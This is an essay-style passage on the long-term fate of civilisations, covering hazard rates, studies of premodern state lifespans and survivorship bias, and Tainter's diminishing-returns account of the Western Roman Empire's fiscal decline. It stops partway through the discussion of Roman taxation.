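# The long-term fate of technological civilisations: collapse, stagnation, survival and selection

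## What it means for a civilisation to collapse, stagnate or survive

A technological civilisation is a society, or a planet's linked societies, whose way of life depends on machines and on large energy supplies beyond muscle and firewood. Earth has had one for roughly 250 years, since the Industrial Revolution. Archaeologists, historians, economists and philosophers have written about whether societies break down, stop developing, die out or last as their technology advances. Much of that writing bears on whether growing technical power makes a society last longer or end sooner.

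Technological advance could raise or lower the risk to a civilisation. The biology that produces vaccines, for example, also makes it easier to design a pathogen. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) model this by giving every level of technology its own dangers and protections, so total risk may rise or fall as a society advances. Nick Bostrom (2009) argues in *The Future of Humanity* that the greatest threats to human survival now come from human activity. Humans have already survived tens of thousands of years of eruptions and meteor impacts, he reasons, so these are unlikely to wipe out the species soon, whereas nuclear weapons and designer viruses are new. He also expects the technologies that create such dangers to help protect against some risks.

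### What can end, and what can come back

A civilisation's state, culture, population and technical capabilities can each end or change. A state, roughly as *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) defines it, is a set of central institutions that extracts resources from the people of a territory and imposes rules on them. A culture is the language, religion and customs that people pass on. A technical capability is something a society can do, such as smelt iron or make fertiliser, and it requires tools, supplies and specialists as well as knowledge.

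A state can end while its people, language and technology survive. The western Roman state ended in the fifth century, but most of its people lived on and their Latin developed into French, Spanish and Italian. When the Soviet Union ended in 1991, its successor states inherited working reactors and rockets.

State termination is the end of a state as a political unit by any means, including conquest or a change of dynasty. Kemp's list of more than 440 states may even count Rome's change from republic to empire as a termination. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge (CSER) also offers a stricter version of the list, in which a state ends only when it loses its independence for more than 25 years. CSER warns that not all of the endings were collapses.

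Collapse is a rapid, lasting loss of a society's political organisation and specialisation, and usually of much of its population. The idea owes most to the American anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who in 1988 defined collapse as a "rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity" (quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Collapse*). Complexity here means the number of distinct roles, institutions and rules in a society, all of which take energy to maintain. Sabin Roman's *Theories and Models* (2023) lists outward signs of complexity, including social ranks, specialised trades, monuments, long-distance trade and a single government over a wide territory. Archaeologists speak of collapse when most of these disappear or shrink sharply. The geographer Jared Diamond's definition, which *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018) adopts, also counts a drastic fall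 in population, and requires the loss to cover a considerable area for an extended time.

Some researchers reject definitions like Tainter's because they count the break-up of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century as a collapse, though most people would celebrate it. *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, from the University of British Columbia, therefore proposes defining collapse as the loss of a society's collective capacity to meet its people's basic needs. The objection is fair against anyone who uses "collapse" to mean "disaster", but it seems easier to keep the word descriptive and then ask, case by case, who suffered. In *mapping out collapse research* (Existential Crunch, 2023), F. U. Jehn reports that many people's lives improved when a coercive state fell, since they no longer paid its taxes and had lost little else. Jehn also finds that researchers who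 disagree about the definition still cite the same events.

Stagnation is a lasting halt in technological development without collapse. A stagnant society might be populous and comfortable.

Recovery means that a society, or whoever succeeds it, regains the capacities it lost. How long a collapse lasts does not settle whether it is reversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a loss may persist for centuries and still end in recovery, and that recovery need not bring back the old institutions or machines. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) treats a planet's technological activity as intermittent, with dormant periods between active ones.

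The chance of recovery after a global catastrophe depends a good deal on farming, according to Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*. The first generations afterwards would remember agriculture and might still have seeds improved by thousands of years of breeding, but they would also inherit damaged soils and depleted deposits of phosphorus, a crucial fertiliser. If they failed to restart farming early, a later return to a cold or unstable climate could make it impossible for a very long time.

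A species goes extinct when all its members die and it leaves no successor. Bostrom distinguishes this from humans evolving, or remaking themselves, into something else. Even a severe collapse can fall far short of extinction. Bostrom imagines a pandemic that kills 95% of humanity and spares only those who quarantined themselves in time. Today that would leave about 400 million people, twice his estimate of the world population in the year 1. Baum and colleagues found estimates of the smallest population that could sustain itself ranging from 150 people to 40,000, and cite evidence that bands of perhaps 70 may have first settled the Americas and Polynesia. They add that a group so small, in a damaged environment, could easily die out later from disease or internal strife.

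### Hazard rates and survival curves

Researchers compare a dynasty with a species, or one danger with another, using two measures that statisticians developed for human deaths and machine failures. The hazard rate is the chance that something still existing will end in a given year. The survival curve gives the probability that it still exists after a given time or, for a group, the share of members that do. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) applied both measures to hundreds of premodern states.

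If the hazard rate is a constant, h, the chance of lasting t years is exp(−ht), and the mean lifetime, which equals the area under the survival curve, is 1/h. A state with a hazard of 0.5% a year (h = 0.005) therefore has a mean lifetime of 200 years and a chance of exp(−0.5), or 61%, of surviving any given century. That chance doesn't depend on age, so a state that has stood for 900 years is as likely to survive the next hundred as a new one. The philosopher Toby Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, calls such a process memoryless. The chances for successive centuries multiply, so a new state has a 37% chance of lasting two centuries, 8% of lasting five, and under 1% of lasting ten. Half of all such states would be gone after 139 years, well short of the mean, because a few very long-lived ones pull the average up.

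Real hazards need not be constant. A human adult's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, which is ageing in statistical terms. A group's average hazard can fall with age because its members learn and grow sturdier, but Ord shows that it can also fall because the fragile members disappear first. If half of a group of states are fragile, with a hazard of 1% a year, and half are sturdy, with a hazard of 0.1%, the average hazard starts at 0.55%. After 300 years nearly all the fragile states have gone, and the average among the survivors is about 0.16%, though no state has become safer.

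A civilisation can last indefinitely only if its hazard, the yearly risk that it ends, falls towards zero fast enough. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the chance of never ending is exp(−X), where X is the sum of the hazard over all future time. If the hazard begins at 0.5% and falls by 1% of its value each year, X is 0.5 and the chance of lasting for ever is 61%. If the hazard settles at any fixed level above zero, X grows without limit and the civilisation is certain to end eventually. Stagnation that holds the hazard at such a level therefore doesn't provide lasting safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and with enough repeats one of them would presumably go wrong.

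Some dangers, such as the first use of an untried technology, occur only once. A single event with a 10% chance of ending a civilisation lowers the rest of its survival curve by a tenth, whenever the event occurs. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* contrasts this with a continuing hazard, which determines how steeply the curve falls, so reducing the hazard early does more good than reducing it by the same amount later.

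### Three kinds of explanation

Explanations of why societies fail fall roughly into three kinds.

One explanation for collapse is that civilisations break down from within. The North African historian Ibn Khaldun argued in 1377 that the solidarity that brings a group to power fades as its rulers grow remote from everyone else, until a more united group from the margins replaces them. In the twentieth century, Arnold Toynbee blamed a creative minority that stops solving problems and instead imposes its rule.

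Another is outside catastrophe, which takes in invasion and defeat by a rival as well as drought, epidemic and volcanic eruption.

The remaining kind is mismanaged energy and resources, as when a society fells its forests or exhausts its soil. The usual pattern is overshoot, in which population or consumption grows beyond what the resources can support and then declines. Thomas Malthus made the classic version of this argument in 1798, when he claimed that population tends to grow faster than the food supply.

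Sabin Roman objects to explaining collapse by invasion, natural disaster, elite mismanagement or scarcity alone. Rome had held off attackers at its frontier many times before, Minoan Crete had known earthquakes, and elites mismanage things in every century. Scarcity has usually led societies to add administrators and new techniques, which makes them more complex. A condition that was present all along cannot by itself explain why the end came when it did. This objection is strong against explanations that name only a type of event, but weaker when there is evidence that a particular drought was longer or deeper than any the society had survived.

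Most researchers now think that societies collapse from a combination of causes. The archaeologist Timothy Kohler says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that outside shocks are often "just triggers" whose effect depends on a society's internal dynamics. In the simple picture Jehn suggests, a society's resilience rises and falls with its decisions, shocks of different sizes arrive from time to time, and the society collapses when a shock is larger than its resilience can absorb. A frail society may therefore last for centuries if it is lucky enough to avoid large shocks, while a single enormous shock may destroy even a robust one. In the terms used above, the hazard rate is the chance that this year's worst shock exceeds this year's resilience. This picture can fit any history unless somebody measures resilience before the shock.

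Causes can also feed back on one another. In Malthus's loop, population growth leaves less food per person, which limits further growth. The economist Ester Boserup added an opposing loop, in which more people produce more inventions and those inventions increase the food supply. Whether technology sustains a society or only delays its decline depends on which loop is stronger, and for how long.

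### Why the evidence is hard to use

Past societies were regional and mostly agrarian. Bostrom notes that every collapse in history has been local, and that other advanced societies survived to carry on. Today there is one global industrial civilisation, with nobody outside it to carry on if it fails. This makes the modern world safer in some ways and more fragile in others. Trade can bring grain to a region whose harvest has failed, but the same links can spread a failure. Peasants who grow their own food can survive the fall of their government, but most people now depend on others for food and water. Baum and colleagues expect that after a breakdown subsistence farmers, among the poorest people alive today, might be the best off.

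It is also hard to estimate hazard rates from a sample of one. If industrial civilisation had a constant hazard of 0.5% a year, it would have had a 29% chance of lasting its first 250 years; at 0.1% the chance would have been 78%. Its survival so far is unsurprising at either rate, but its mean lifetime would be 200 years at the higher rate and 1,000 at the lower. Arguments from age alone are no more precise. The astrophysicist J. R. Gott reasoned that we are probably not living at the very beginning or very end of humanity's existence, and concluded with 95% confidence that the species has between 5,100 and 7.8 million years left.

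Older societies provide many more cases, but these are uneven. Kemp counts states because "civilisations" have no agreed boundaries or dates, but he still had to leave out the Maya, the Indus Valley and Rapa Nui because it was unclear whether they were states or when they began and ended. The largest body of statistics therefore omits some of the most famous stories of collapse. Marten Scheffer, who led the study of premodern states, accepts that modern societies differ from them in many ways but told the University of Exeter that they cannot expect to be immune to the same mechanisms. He may well be right, but this cannot be shown with data from premodern states.

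### Long-run outcomes

Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four groups: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. In recurrent collapse, global civilisation falls and survivors rebuild it in an endless cycle. In a plateau, technology levels off at or somewhat above its present level and stays there. In posthumanity, technological or economic development has radically changed human life, for example by making it many times longer, whether or not anyone has altered human biology.

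He thinks recurrent collapse and the plateau become less likely over longer timescales. Endless collapse needs a cause strong enough to bring down every civilisation that arises but never strong enough to kill everyone. If each cycle carries some chance that civilisation will either advance beyond the cycle or go extinct, the pattern will eventually end unless that chance shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

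Technology would plateau only if something kept it from advancing. Bostrom finds no law of physics that would do this, and doubts that technical difficulty could block every route to further progress at once. A decision to stop would have to bind every country for tens of thousands of years, though he grants that a very stable regime with strong powers of surveillance might enforce one. His case against a plateau is incomplete because his list of possible causes leaves out a shrinking population, which could slow invention without any decision to stop.

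Baum and colleagues instead distinguish four trajectories: the status quo, in which civilisation stays broadly as it is; catastrophe; technological transformation; and astronomical expansion, in which civilisation spreads beyond Earth. These overlap, since a technological breakthrough could lead to catastrophe or to expansion into space. Catastrophe includes extinction, but also survival without industry or even farming, whether or not civilisation later recovers. Baum and colleagues count a civilisation as human if it traces back to the present population, even if machines run it.

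They think the status quo is unlikely to last. The warming Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years, and the record of mass extinctions suggests that something else would end it long before then. They concede that they may underrate the durability of present arrangements, but think that people living inside a civilisation can overrate it at least as easily.

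## Premodern states: does the risk of ending rise with age?

The largest study of how long states last suggests that they weaken with age, up to a point. Scheffer and colleagues found that a premodern state's yearly risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its founding and then levelled off.

Their evidence came from two databases. Luke Kemp's Mortality of States dataset (MOROS) supplied 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and Seshat, a databank of historical societies that archaeologists and historians maintain, supplied 291. According to Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), the study left out more recent states partly because some still exist and partly because modern states work differently. Both databases gave the same shape of curve. Kemp notes in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as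 time passes* (2025) that a separate analysis of historical crises put the average lifespan at about 201 years. Scheffer told Resource that a state's constitutional form made very little difference to its chances of survival.

### How lifespans reveal ageing

Nobody can observe a state's risk of ending directly. Researchers infer it from the spread of lifespans in a large group.

If a state's risk of ending, or hazard, stays constant with age, lifespans follow an exponential curve, on which short lifespans are the most common. If the hazard rises with age, fewer states end early and lifespans cluster around a typical length, as human lifespans do. If lifespans follow a power law, the hazard falls roughly in proportion to one divided by the state's age. A state that has lasted 400 years is then as likely to last another 400 as a state that has lasted 100 years is to last another 100. Many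 states in such a group are short-lived, and a few last extremely long.

The table shows the chance of surviving another century under each pattern, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates. In the third column, the yearly risk rises linearly from zero to 0.8% over 200 years and then stays there, which gives a mean lifetime of about 214 years. The states whose risk does not change with age have the same mean lifetime.

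| Age of state | Ageless | Risk rises for 200 years, then levels off | Risk keeps rising | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 63% | 82% | 82% | 50% |
| 100 years | 63% | 55% | 55% | 67% |
| 200 years | 63% | 45% | 37% | 75% |
| 500 years | 63% | 45% | 11% | 86% |

Scheffer and colleagues found a pattern like the one in the third column, where the risk rises and then levels off. With the numbers used here, about one state in 1,300 would reach its thousandth year, but only one in 500 million would if the risk kept rising at the same pace. They use the levelling-off to explain why a few states persisted for millennia while almost no human lives much past 100.

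Earlier, smaller studies had found other patterns. Samuel Arbesman analysed 42 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE and concluded that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. A study of 22 Chinese dynasties, from 221 BCE to 1912 CE, found that their lifespans followed a power law. It attributed this to self-organised criticality, in which a system builds up strain by itself and releases it in breakdowns of every size, like slides on a growing sandpile. Kemp considers both studies too narrow, because Arbesman missed some empires and all of those after 600 CE, and the other study covers only China. With 22 cases, it is also very hard to tell a power law from other curves.

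Harper's *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, like Arbesman's work, found a constant risk of ending. It used 87 civilisations from an earlier list of Kemp's, which had lasted between 14 and 1,150 years, and put the risk at 0.35% a year. (At that rate half would be gone after 198 years, although Harper gives 82.) The method was not well suited to finding the pattern that Scheffer and colleagues later reported, because Harper counted the survivors at wide intervals, such as every hundred years. The first two centuries therefore contributed only two or three points to the graph, and a rise in risk during them would barely have bent the line.

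Individual states might keep weakening with age even after Scheffer's curve levels off, because the fragile ones disappear first and their loss can keep the group's average risk flat. If each state had its own constant risk, the group's average could only fall over time. A genuine rise over the first two centuries would therefore be good evidence that individual states become more vulnerable. Whether the rise is genuine depends on which states the databases contain.

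### What MOROS counts

Kemp built MOROS from the political scientist Rein Taagepera's surveys of empires, a four-volume encyclopedia of empire, the Correlates of War project and Seshat. After removing duplicates, he added 22 entries from specialist works, mostly on Chinese dynasties and Korean kingdoms. Because MOROS draws partly on Seshat, the agreement between the two databases is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

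The dates follow rough agreement among experts about when a state began and ended, with no numerical threshold. Experts seldom define either event, and standards may differ between fields. For example, the eastern Roman Empire could have ended in 1453, when Constantinople fell to the Ottomans, in 1204, when crusaders sacked the city and divided the empire's lands, or in the seventh century, when it lost much of its territory to the Islamic caliphates. Counting from 395, when the Roman Empire divided for good, that gives a lifespan of more than 1,000 years, about 800, or less than 300. Scheffer and colleagues ran their analysis with both the highest and the lowest credible dates, which should deal with this kind of uncertainty but not with a bias that the experts share.

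Kemp left out 30 polities as too uncertain. The best known are the Maya and Rapa Nui, but the Venetian Empire and the Papal States, which both lasted for centuries, were also excluded, so the exclusions don't obviously bias the sample towards long-lived or short-lived states. Kemp's test of statehood might favour long-lived ones, because it required institutions that could work without relying on the ruler's charisma. This would tend to rule out a conqueror's realm that fell apart when he died.

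MOROS also counts a change of dynasty as an ending, even when it was only a coup and the same officials kept collecting the same taxes. Its figures for China therefore partly measure how long ruling families last. A family can lose power because an heir is a child or because brothers fight over the throne, and neither is much evidence of the state's health. Kemp reports for the BBC that dynasties tend to be shorter-lived than other states, but that the risk of ending still rose with age when the team left them out. Including dynasties therefore lowers the average lifespan but does not account for the rising risk.

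The curve shows the risk of state termination, so an increase in coups would look the same as an increase in collapses. CSER advises researchers to run any analysis on every version of the data, including the stricter one based on lost independence and a list of 59 empires that exceeded a million square kilometres. Kemp told NZCity that these largest empires lasted 155 years on average, so their size did not make them last longer.

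### Missing short-lived states

The most serious challenge to the ageing result is that young states may seem safe only because those that ended early left no record. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, gives several reasons to expect this. A state that fell within a few years may have left nothing for archaeologists to find. Historians may classify a brief regime as a revolt or revolution, as they might the eleven-year Commonwealth of England. Seshat mostly records conditions once a century, so it could miss a state that rose and fell between two sampling dates.

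Wand's alternative model assumes that every state faces a constant risk of ending, and that its chance of entering the database is 1 − exp(−λt), where t is how long it lasted and λ sets how quickly that chance approaches 1. Suppose that half of all states end within 100 years, and that a state lasting 100 years has a 50% chance of being recorded. A 20-year state would then have a 13% chance and a 300-year state an 88% chance. The recorded lifespans would peak at around 100 years, and few states would seem to have ended early, even though the risk of ending was the same at every age.

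Wand fitted this constant-risk model to both databases and compared it with Scheffer and colleagues' ageing model using the Akaike information criterion, a score of model fit on which lower is better. On MOROS the ageing model scored about 1.1 points better (odds of roughly 1.7 to 1), a difference Wand treats as negligible. On Seshat the margin was slightly larger, but Wand still judged the constant-risk model reasonably accurate. Wand does not claim to have refuted the ageing result. Scheffer and colleagues had themselves acknowledged a bias against poorly documented areas.

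There is some reason beyond its fit to take the alternative seriously. For humans, the day of birth is the most dangerous, according to Our World in Data's *How do the risks of death change as people age?*, and the risk falls through infancy before it climbs in adulthood. One would expect new states, with untested governments and defeated rivals nearby, to have a dangerous early period too, but the fitted curve has none. China may be the place to look for one, because its historians recorded even very brief dynasties. One of the regimes that followed the Tang lasted only four years. This may be why the study with many short lives and a few long ones was the Chinese one. On the lifespans alone, the ageing hypothesis seems to me only slightly ahead of its rival.

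### Why states might weaken

The lifespans do not show causes, as Scheffer concedes. He and his colleagues suggest mechanisms that could plausibly build up over two centuries. A growing population may wear out its soil and forests. Institutions may accumulate and need more resources to run, as in Tainter's theory of complexity. Wealth may become concentrated among fewer people, or elites may design institutions mainly to extract resources from everyone else. Kemp puts most weight on inequality, which he calls "the master variable behind crisis and collapse".

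Any of these could make a society slower to recover from shocks, and researchers can sometimes measure that without a list of states. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, did so for the maize farmers of the American Southwest between AD 500 and 1300. Tree rings in their building timbers show the exact year each tree was felled, which gives a yearly record of construction. Building came in several long spells, each ending in a sharp drop as communities dispersed and changed their architecture and pottery.

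The study looked for critical slowing down, a tendency of many systems to recover more slowly as they approach a tipping point. A community that makes up half of any lost ground each year has 3% of a disturbance left after five years, while one that makes up a tenth has 59% left. When recovery is slow, new shocks add to what remains of old ones, so each year comes to resemble the year before (a rise in autocorrelation) and the swings grow larger (a rise in variance). The researchers removed the long-term trend from the building record, measured both signals in a moving window, usually of 60 years, and compared the results with 1,000 randomised series that had similar fluctuations.

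Both signals rose before four of the five drops in building. The probability that all the rises in autocorrelation occurred by chance was about 0.4%, though two of the four were weak individually. Drought alone could not explain the endings, because bad years for maize occurred throughout and two spells ended in downturns milder than ones people had survived earlier. The researchers suspect that the villages' own growth weakened them. Fields lay farther away, yields per head fell, and in part of the region peaks in wealth differences came just before peaks in violence. People may also have clung to their villages and rituals because they had already invested so much in them.

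The exception is the most famous case, which is also the largest. In the late thirteenth century the whole remaining farming population left the Four Corners, where Utah, Colorado, Arizona and New Mexico now meet. The previous decades showed no clear slowing, and the climate worsened severely around the time people left. The same method supports internal decay in four other cases, but here Scheffer and colleagues attribute the departure to external factors.

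The gaps between the main Pueblo crises, which Kemp dates to about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, average 195 years, close to the two centuries over which a state's risk of ending rises. The match is suggestive, but there are only three gaps, ranging from 140 to 255 years. The Pueblo communities were also not states, and many of their people moved and rebuilt elsewhere. Kemp cites similar slowing among the first farmers of Neolithic Europe. Scheffer told Resource that most premodern states lack the data for such a test.

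### Elite competition and hostile neighbours

*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett, 2022) gives one possible explanation for a 200-year timescale. It simulates Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE as a grid of regions, with states that fight over farmland. In each state, farmers feed a small class of warriors. Every two years a state may attack its neighbours, and it takes a region if it can bring 20% more warriors there than the defender. A state's army weakens with distance from its supply depot and with the length of its border, so every state eventually reaches a limit.

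The warrior class keeps growing after expansion stops, so too many people born to privilege compete for a fixed amount of land and income. Historians call this elite overproduction. In the model, when the number of warriors in any region reaches 85% of what the region can support, the state splits into two factions, which fight a civil war. Neighbours can then seize land that neither faction can hold.

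Over 32 runs, 30% of states ended through this internal breakdown and neighbours annexed the rest. Isolated early states lasted about 500 years before breaking down, but the states that formed from their remains lasted only about 200. The later states broke down sooner because they started with more people. The model's population grows by at most 1.35% a year, and growth slows as the population nears its limit. Without war or migration, a population that starts at 28% of its limit takes 200 years to reach 85%, while one that starts at under 1% takes 500.

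The model reproduced 73% of the variation in where large states appeared over the 3,000 years, and matched their number and durations fairly well, even though it left out plagues, trade and differences between institutions. But a good match does not establish the cause. Bennett assumed the 85% threshold, and several other settings came from fitting the model to the historical record. The model also produced too few states in Europe after AD 500, and made them too large. Because it assumes that the risk of an internal crisis rises with a state's age, it cannot be independent evidence that real states become more likely to end as they age.

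Bennett's model also links the internal and external explanations. Large states were more likely to break down from within because they had fewer rivals strong enough to conquer them, and all of the largest empires ended that way. Smaller states were usually conquered before they could break down. A global civilisation would have no neighbours, so internal breakdown would be the only one of the model's two endings left. However, the model covers farming societies without industrial growth, and Scheffer thinks modern technology and economic cooperation may have a stabilising effect.

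### States and species

Scheffer and colleagues liken a state to an animal that grows old. Comparing a state to a species leads to a different expectation, because a species has no body to wear out. In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen plotted how long thousands of groups of related species, such as genera and families, had lasted in the fossil record. On a logarithmic scale the survival curves were roughly straight lines, which means that a group's risk of extinction stayed about the same as it aged. He proposed a law of constant extinction, which states that among organisms with a similar way of life, the chance of dying out does not depend on how long a group has existed. The rate differs between ways of life.

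Van Valen explained the law with the Red Queen hypothesis, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in the same place. Species compete for limited resources, so when one improves, its rivals, prey or hosts are worse off. They adapt in turn, which undoes the advantage. An old species has had more time to adapt, but so have its competitors, so it is no safer than a young one. Harper applies the idea to civilisations, which must spend energy adjusting to constant change just to keep their position.

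A constant hazard does not prove the Red Queen hypothesis, because asteroids or climate changes that strike without regard to age would also produce straight lines. The law itself has held up only in part. In 2008 Seth Finnegan, Jonathan Payne and Steve Wang reported that, for much of the last half-billion years, young genera of marine animals were more likely to die out than old ones. In 2018 Oskar Hagen and colleagues studied fossils of land carnivores, allowing for species that had left none, and also found the highest extinction rate among young species. But when they used a family tree of living carnivores instead, the risk appeared to rise with age. For biologists, as for historians, the answer depends on the record and on how they correct for what is missing from it.

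They also have to decide what counts as an ending. When a lineage changes so much that palaeontologists give its later members a new name, the old species disappears from the record even though its descendants live on. This is called pseudoextinction. Rome's change from republic to empire is the political equivalent, as are many changes of dynasty. The stricter version of MOROS excludes most such cases by counting only endings in which a state lost its independence, much as a biologist might count whole lineages instead of named species.

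The analogy works best for the statistics and for how states depend on their rivals. The same survival curves describe dynasties, fossils and businesses. *The mortality of companies*, for example, cites findings that the lifespans of Italian, Spanish and French firms are roughly exponential. In Bennett's simulation, most states are destroyed by other states, and a state's military skill rises because a rival's has risen. When he let every state benefit equally from each military invention, all of them grew stronger and none could dominate, which closely resembles the Red Queen's race.

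The comparison between states and species breaks down because states can do things that species cannot. Two states can merge, as England and Scotland did in 1707, whereas separate animal lineages rarely fuse once they have diverged. States can copy a rival's cavalry or tax system within a generation or so, while most animals inherit their traits only from their parents. A state can also return after disappearing, in a way that no species has. Poland vanished from the map in 1795 and reappeared in 1918, and its language and national memory survived in between.

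States can also reform themselves deliberately. Tim Lenton, one of Scheffer's co-authors, told the University of Exeter that some past societies survived their crises and lasted a long time afterwards, but only by reinventing themselves. If much of the risk comes from institutions that have become rigid with age, a thorough reform might reduce an old state's risk to that of a young one. MOROS is poorly suited to testing this, because it may record a sufficiently thorough reform as the end of one state and the start of another.

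## The Western Roman Empire: rising costs, inequality and outside shocks

Data on how long states last can show when they become vulnerable but not why, so explanations have to come from individual cases. The Western Roman Empire is one of the best documented, and scholars have used it to support nearly every theory of why societies fail. By 476, some eighty years after the empire permanently split into east and west, the West had already lost most of its provinces. That year its mostly Germanic troops mutinied over land, made their commander Odoacer king and deposed the last western emperor.

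### Tainter's theory of diminishing returns

The best-known argument that Rome failed from within is in Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). In his view, societies exist to solve problems, and they usually do so by adding complexity. If harvests fail, a society may dig canals, appoint officials to run them, raise soldiers to protect them and collect taxes to pay for it all. Each addition takes energy, which before fossil fuels meant mostly human labour. People try the easiest and most general solutions first, so each extra unit of energy brings a smaller benefit than the one before, which economists call diminishing marginal returns.

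Most of his measured examples are modern. Between 1850 and 1910, American dairy farmers raised the average cow's milk yield by half through winter milking, better feed and stricter hygiene. But the work per cow rose by 83%, so an hour's labour produced 17.5% less milk than before.

As an invented example, suppose a whole society puts C into complexity and gets a benefit of 20√C, both measured in the same units, such as tonnes of grain. Its net gain is 20√C − C. At C = 100 the benefit is 200 and the net gain is 100, its maximum. At C = 225 the benefit is 300 but the net gain is only 75. At C = 400 the benefit is also 400, so the net gain is zero. The society at 400 would look much grander than the society at 100, with twice the benefit, but it would have nothing to spare. It could not cover a loss of 50 from a war or plague, whereas a society putting in anything from about 9 to 291 could.

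Tainter argues that societies spend more than 100 because new problems keep arriving, and most new spending only restores what people had before. In the example, suppose stronger enemies reduce the benefit to 15√C. To get back to a benefit of 200, the society must raise its spending from 100 to about 178, which leaves a net gain of only 22. If it cut its spending to 56 instead, it would lose many of the benefits of complexity but have a net gain of 56. Foragers can respond to trouble by scattering, and so can farmers with empty land nearby, but crowded societies usually have to spend more.

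Falling returns then endanger a society in two ways. The society spends its reserves on everyday costs, so a large enough shock will eventually bankrupt it. It also loses support, because its people pay more and get less back. Tainter thinks peasants rarely revolt without allies, but they can stop caring who rules them, and landowners and provinces can break away. A new source of energy can postpone both dangers. Industrial societies had coal and oil, while ancient ones mostly had to get new energy by conquest.

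### Conquest and its costs

In the last two centuries BC, each Roman victory helped to pay for the next. In 167 BC the Romans seized the treasury of the king of Macedonia and stopped taxing themselves. The annexation of Pergamon, in what is now western Turkey, doubled the state budget to 200 million sesterces in 130 BC, and the conquest of Syria in 63 BC raised it to 340 million. (Four sesterces made one denarius, the main silver coin.) Julius Caesar took so much gold from Gaul that the price of gold fell by 36%.

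But Rome could take a province's savings only once, and then had to govern and defend it for centuries. Rome also conquered the best targets first. By the time of Augustus, the first emperor (27 BC–AD 14), most of its remaining neighbours were either too strong, like the Parthian Empire in Persia, or too poor, like the peoples of Germany. Augustus stopped expanding after defeats by the Germans. Later conquests in Britain and Dacia (roughly modern Romania) probably never paid for themselves.

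Revenue kept growing after conquest stopped. By the figures Tainter uses, it was at least 2.4 times as high in the 70s as in the middle of Augustus's reign. Spending grew too, and emperors rarely saved. Antoninus Pius did, and he left 675 million denarii when he died in 161, about two years' revenue at the rate of the 70s. Within a few years, a plague and a long war with Germanic peoples had exhausted this reserve, and his successor Marcus Aurelius was auctioning imperial valuables. This is probably the episode that best fits Tainter's theory, because even an unusually large reserve could not cover two shocks at once.

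Costs then rose steeply. A legionary's yearly pay went from 225 denarii under Augustus to 750 by 235, though by then the coins contained about half as much silver. Between 235 and 284 the empire had at least 27 recognised emperors and many more usurpers, each of whom needed an army and a court. The army grew from just over 300,000 men before this crisis to between 500,000 and 600,000 under Diocletian and Constantine, who rebuilt the state around 300, and to 650,000 by the end of the fourth century. The bureaucracy may have doubled under Diocletian alone. This extra spending maintained the empire but brought no new land or plunder, which is what Tainter means by a falling return.

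### Less silver in the coins

Emperors who needed money quickly could mint more coins from the same silver by adding copper. According to the older measurements in Tainter's book, the average denarius was 92% silver under Nero (54–68), 76% under Marcus Aurelius and 58% under Septimius Severus (193–211). By the 260s the coin that had largely replaced it contained less than 5% silver. Tainter regards debasement as a tax on the future to meet current expenses.

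Newer measurements show a much less steady decline. In *The Denarius in the First Century*, Butcher and Ponting drilled into the cores of the coins, because the surface can contain more silver than the inside. They found that Nero cut the silver to about 80% in 64 and then raised it to about 90% before his reign ended. Domitian restored the coin to pure silver in 82 but lowered it to 90% a few years later, and Trajan returned it to 80% in 100. Emperors seem to have wanted good coins and improved them when they could. The University of Liverpool's *Research team sheds light on Roman financial crisis* reports that Rome had also debased its coins by 5–10% around 90–87 BC, during its rise, and then restored them. Debasement alone therefore doesn't show that a state has passed its peak.

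Prices did not follow the silver closely either. Kallmes (2018), in *Imperial Monetary Policy and Social Reaction in Third Century Rome*, calculates that the silver in a denarius, or its equivalent, fell by more than 98% between 160 and 274, from 2.7 grams to 0.04, while the coin's purchasing power fell by only 50–70%. The worst inflation came after the emperor Aurelian improved the coins in 274, and by 301 they had lost at least another 90% of their purchasing power. Kallmes concludes that people had accepted the coins largely because they trusted the emperor, and that the reform destroyed that trust.

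In *Debasement and the decline of Rome*, Butcher counts Tainter among the many scholars who have repeated the older story that a bankrupt state ruined its currency. He finds little evidence of high inflation during the main period of debasement. The debased coins are still good evidence that emperors were short of money, especially after about 200, but they are much weaker evidence that the economy was failing. They provide no evidence that extra complexity had stopped being worth the resources it used.

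### Taxes and deserted land

In Tainter's account, the taxes that covered the state's costs led people to abandon farmland and weakened their loyalty. Diocletian's system taxed land and people at rates that made little allowance for poor soil or bad harvests. Peasants who owned their land owed about a third of the crop, and villages had to pay the taxes of members who had left. One writer of the time complained that taxes doubled between 324 and 364. Under the emperor Valens (364–378), a third to a half of the arable land in some provinces lay deserted. Over a third of the imperial estates around Carthage were deserted in 422.

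Tainter blames taxation for the abandoned farmland because the other explanations fit badly. Exhausted soil cannot explain why farmers abandoned fields in Egypt, where the Nile renewed the land every year. The provinces with the most deserted land were not always the ones that invaders had ravaged. A shortage of labour must have mattered, but some owners gave up estates that still had workers.

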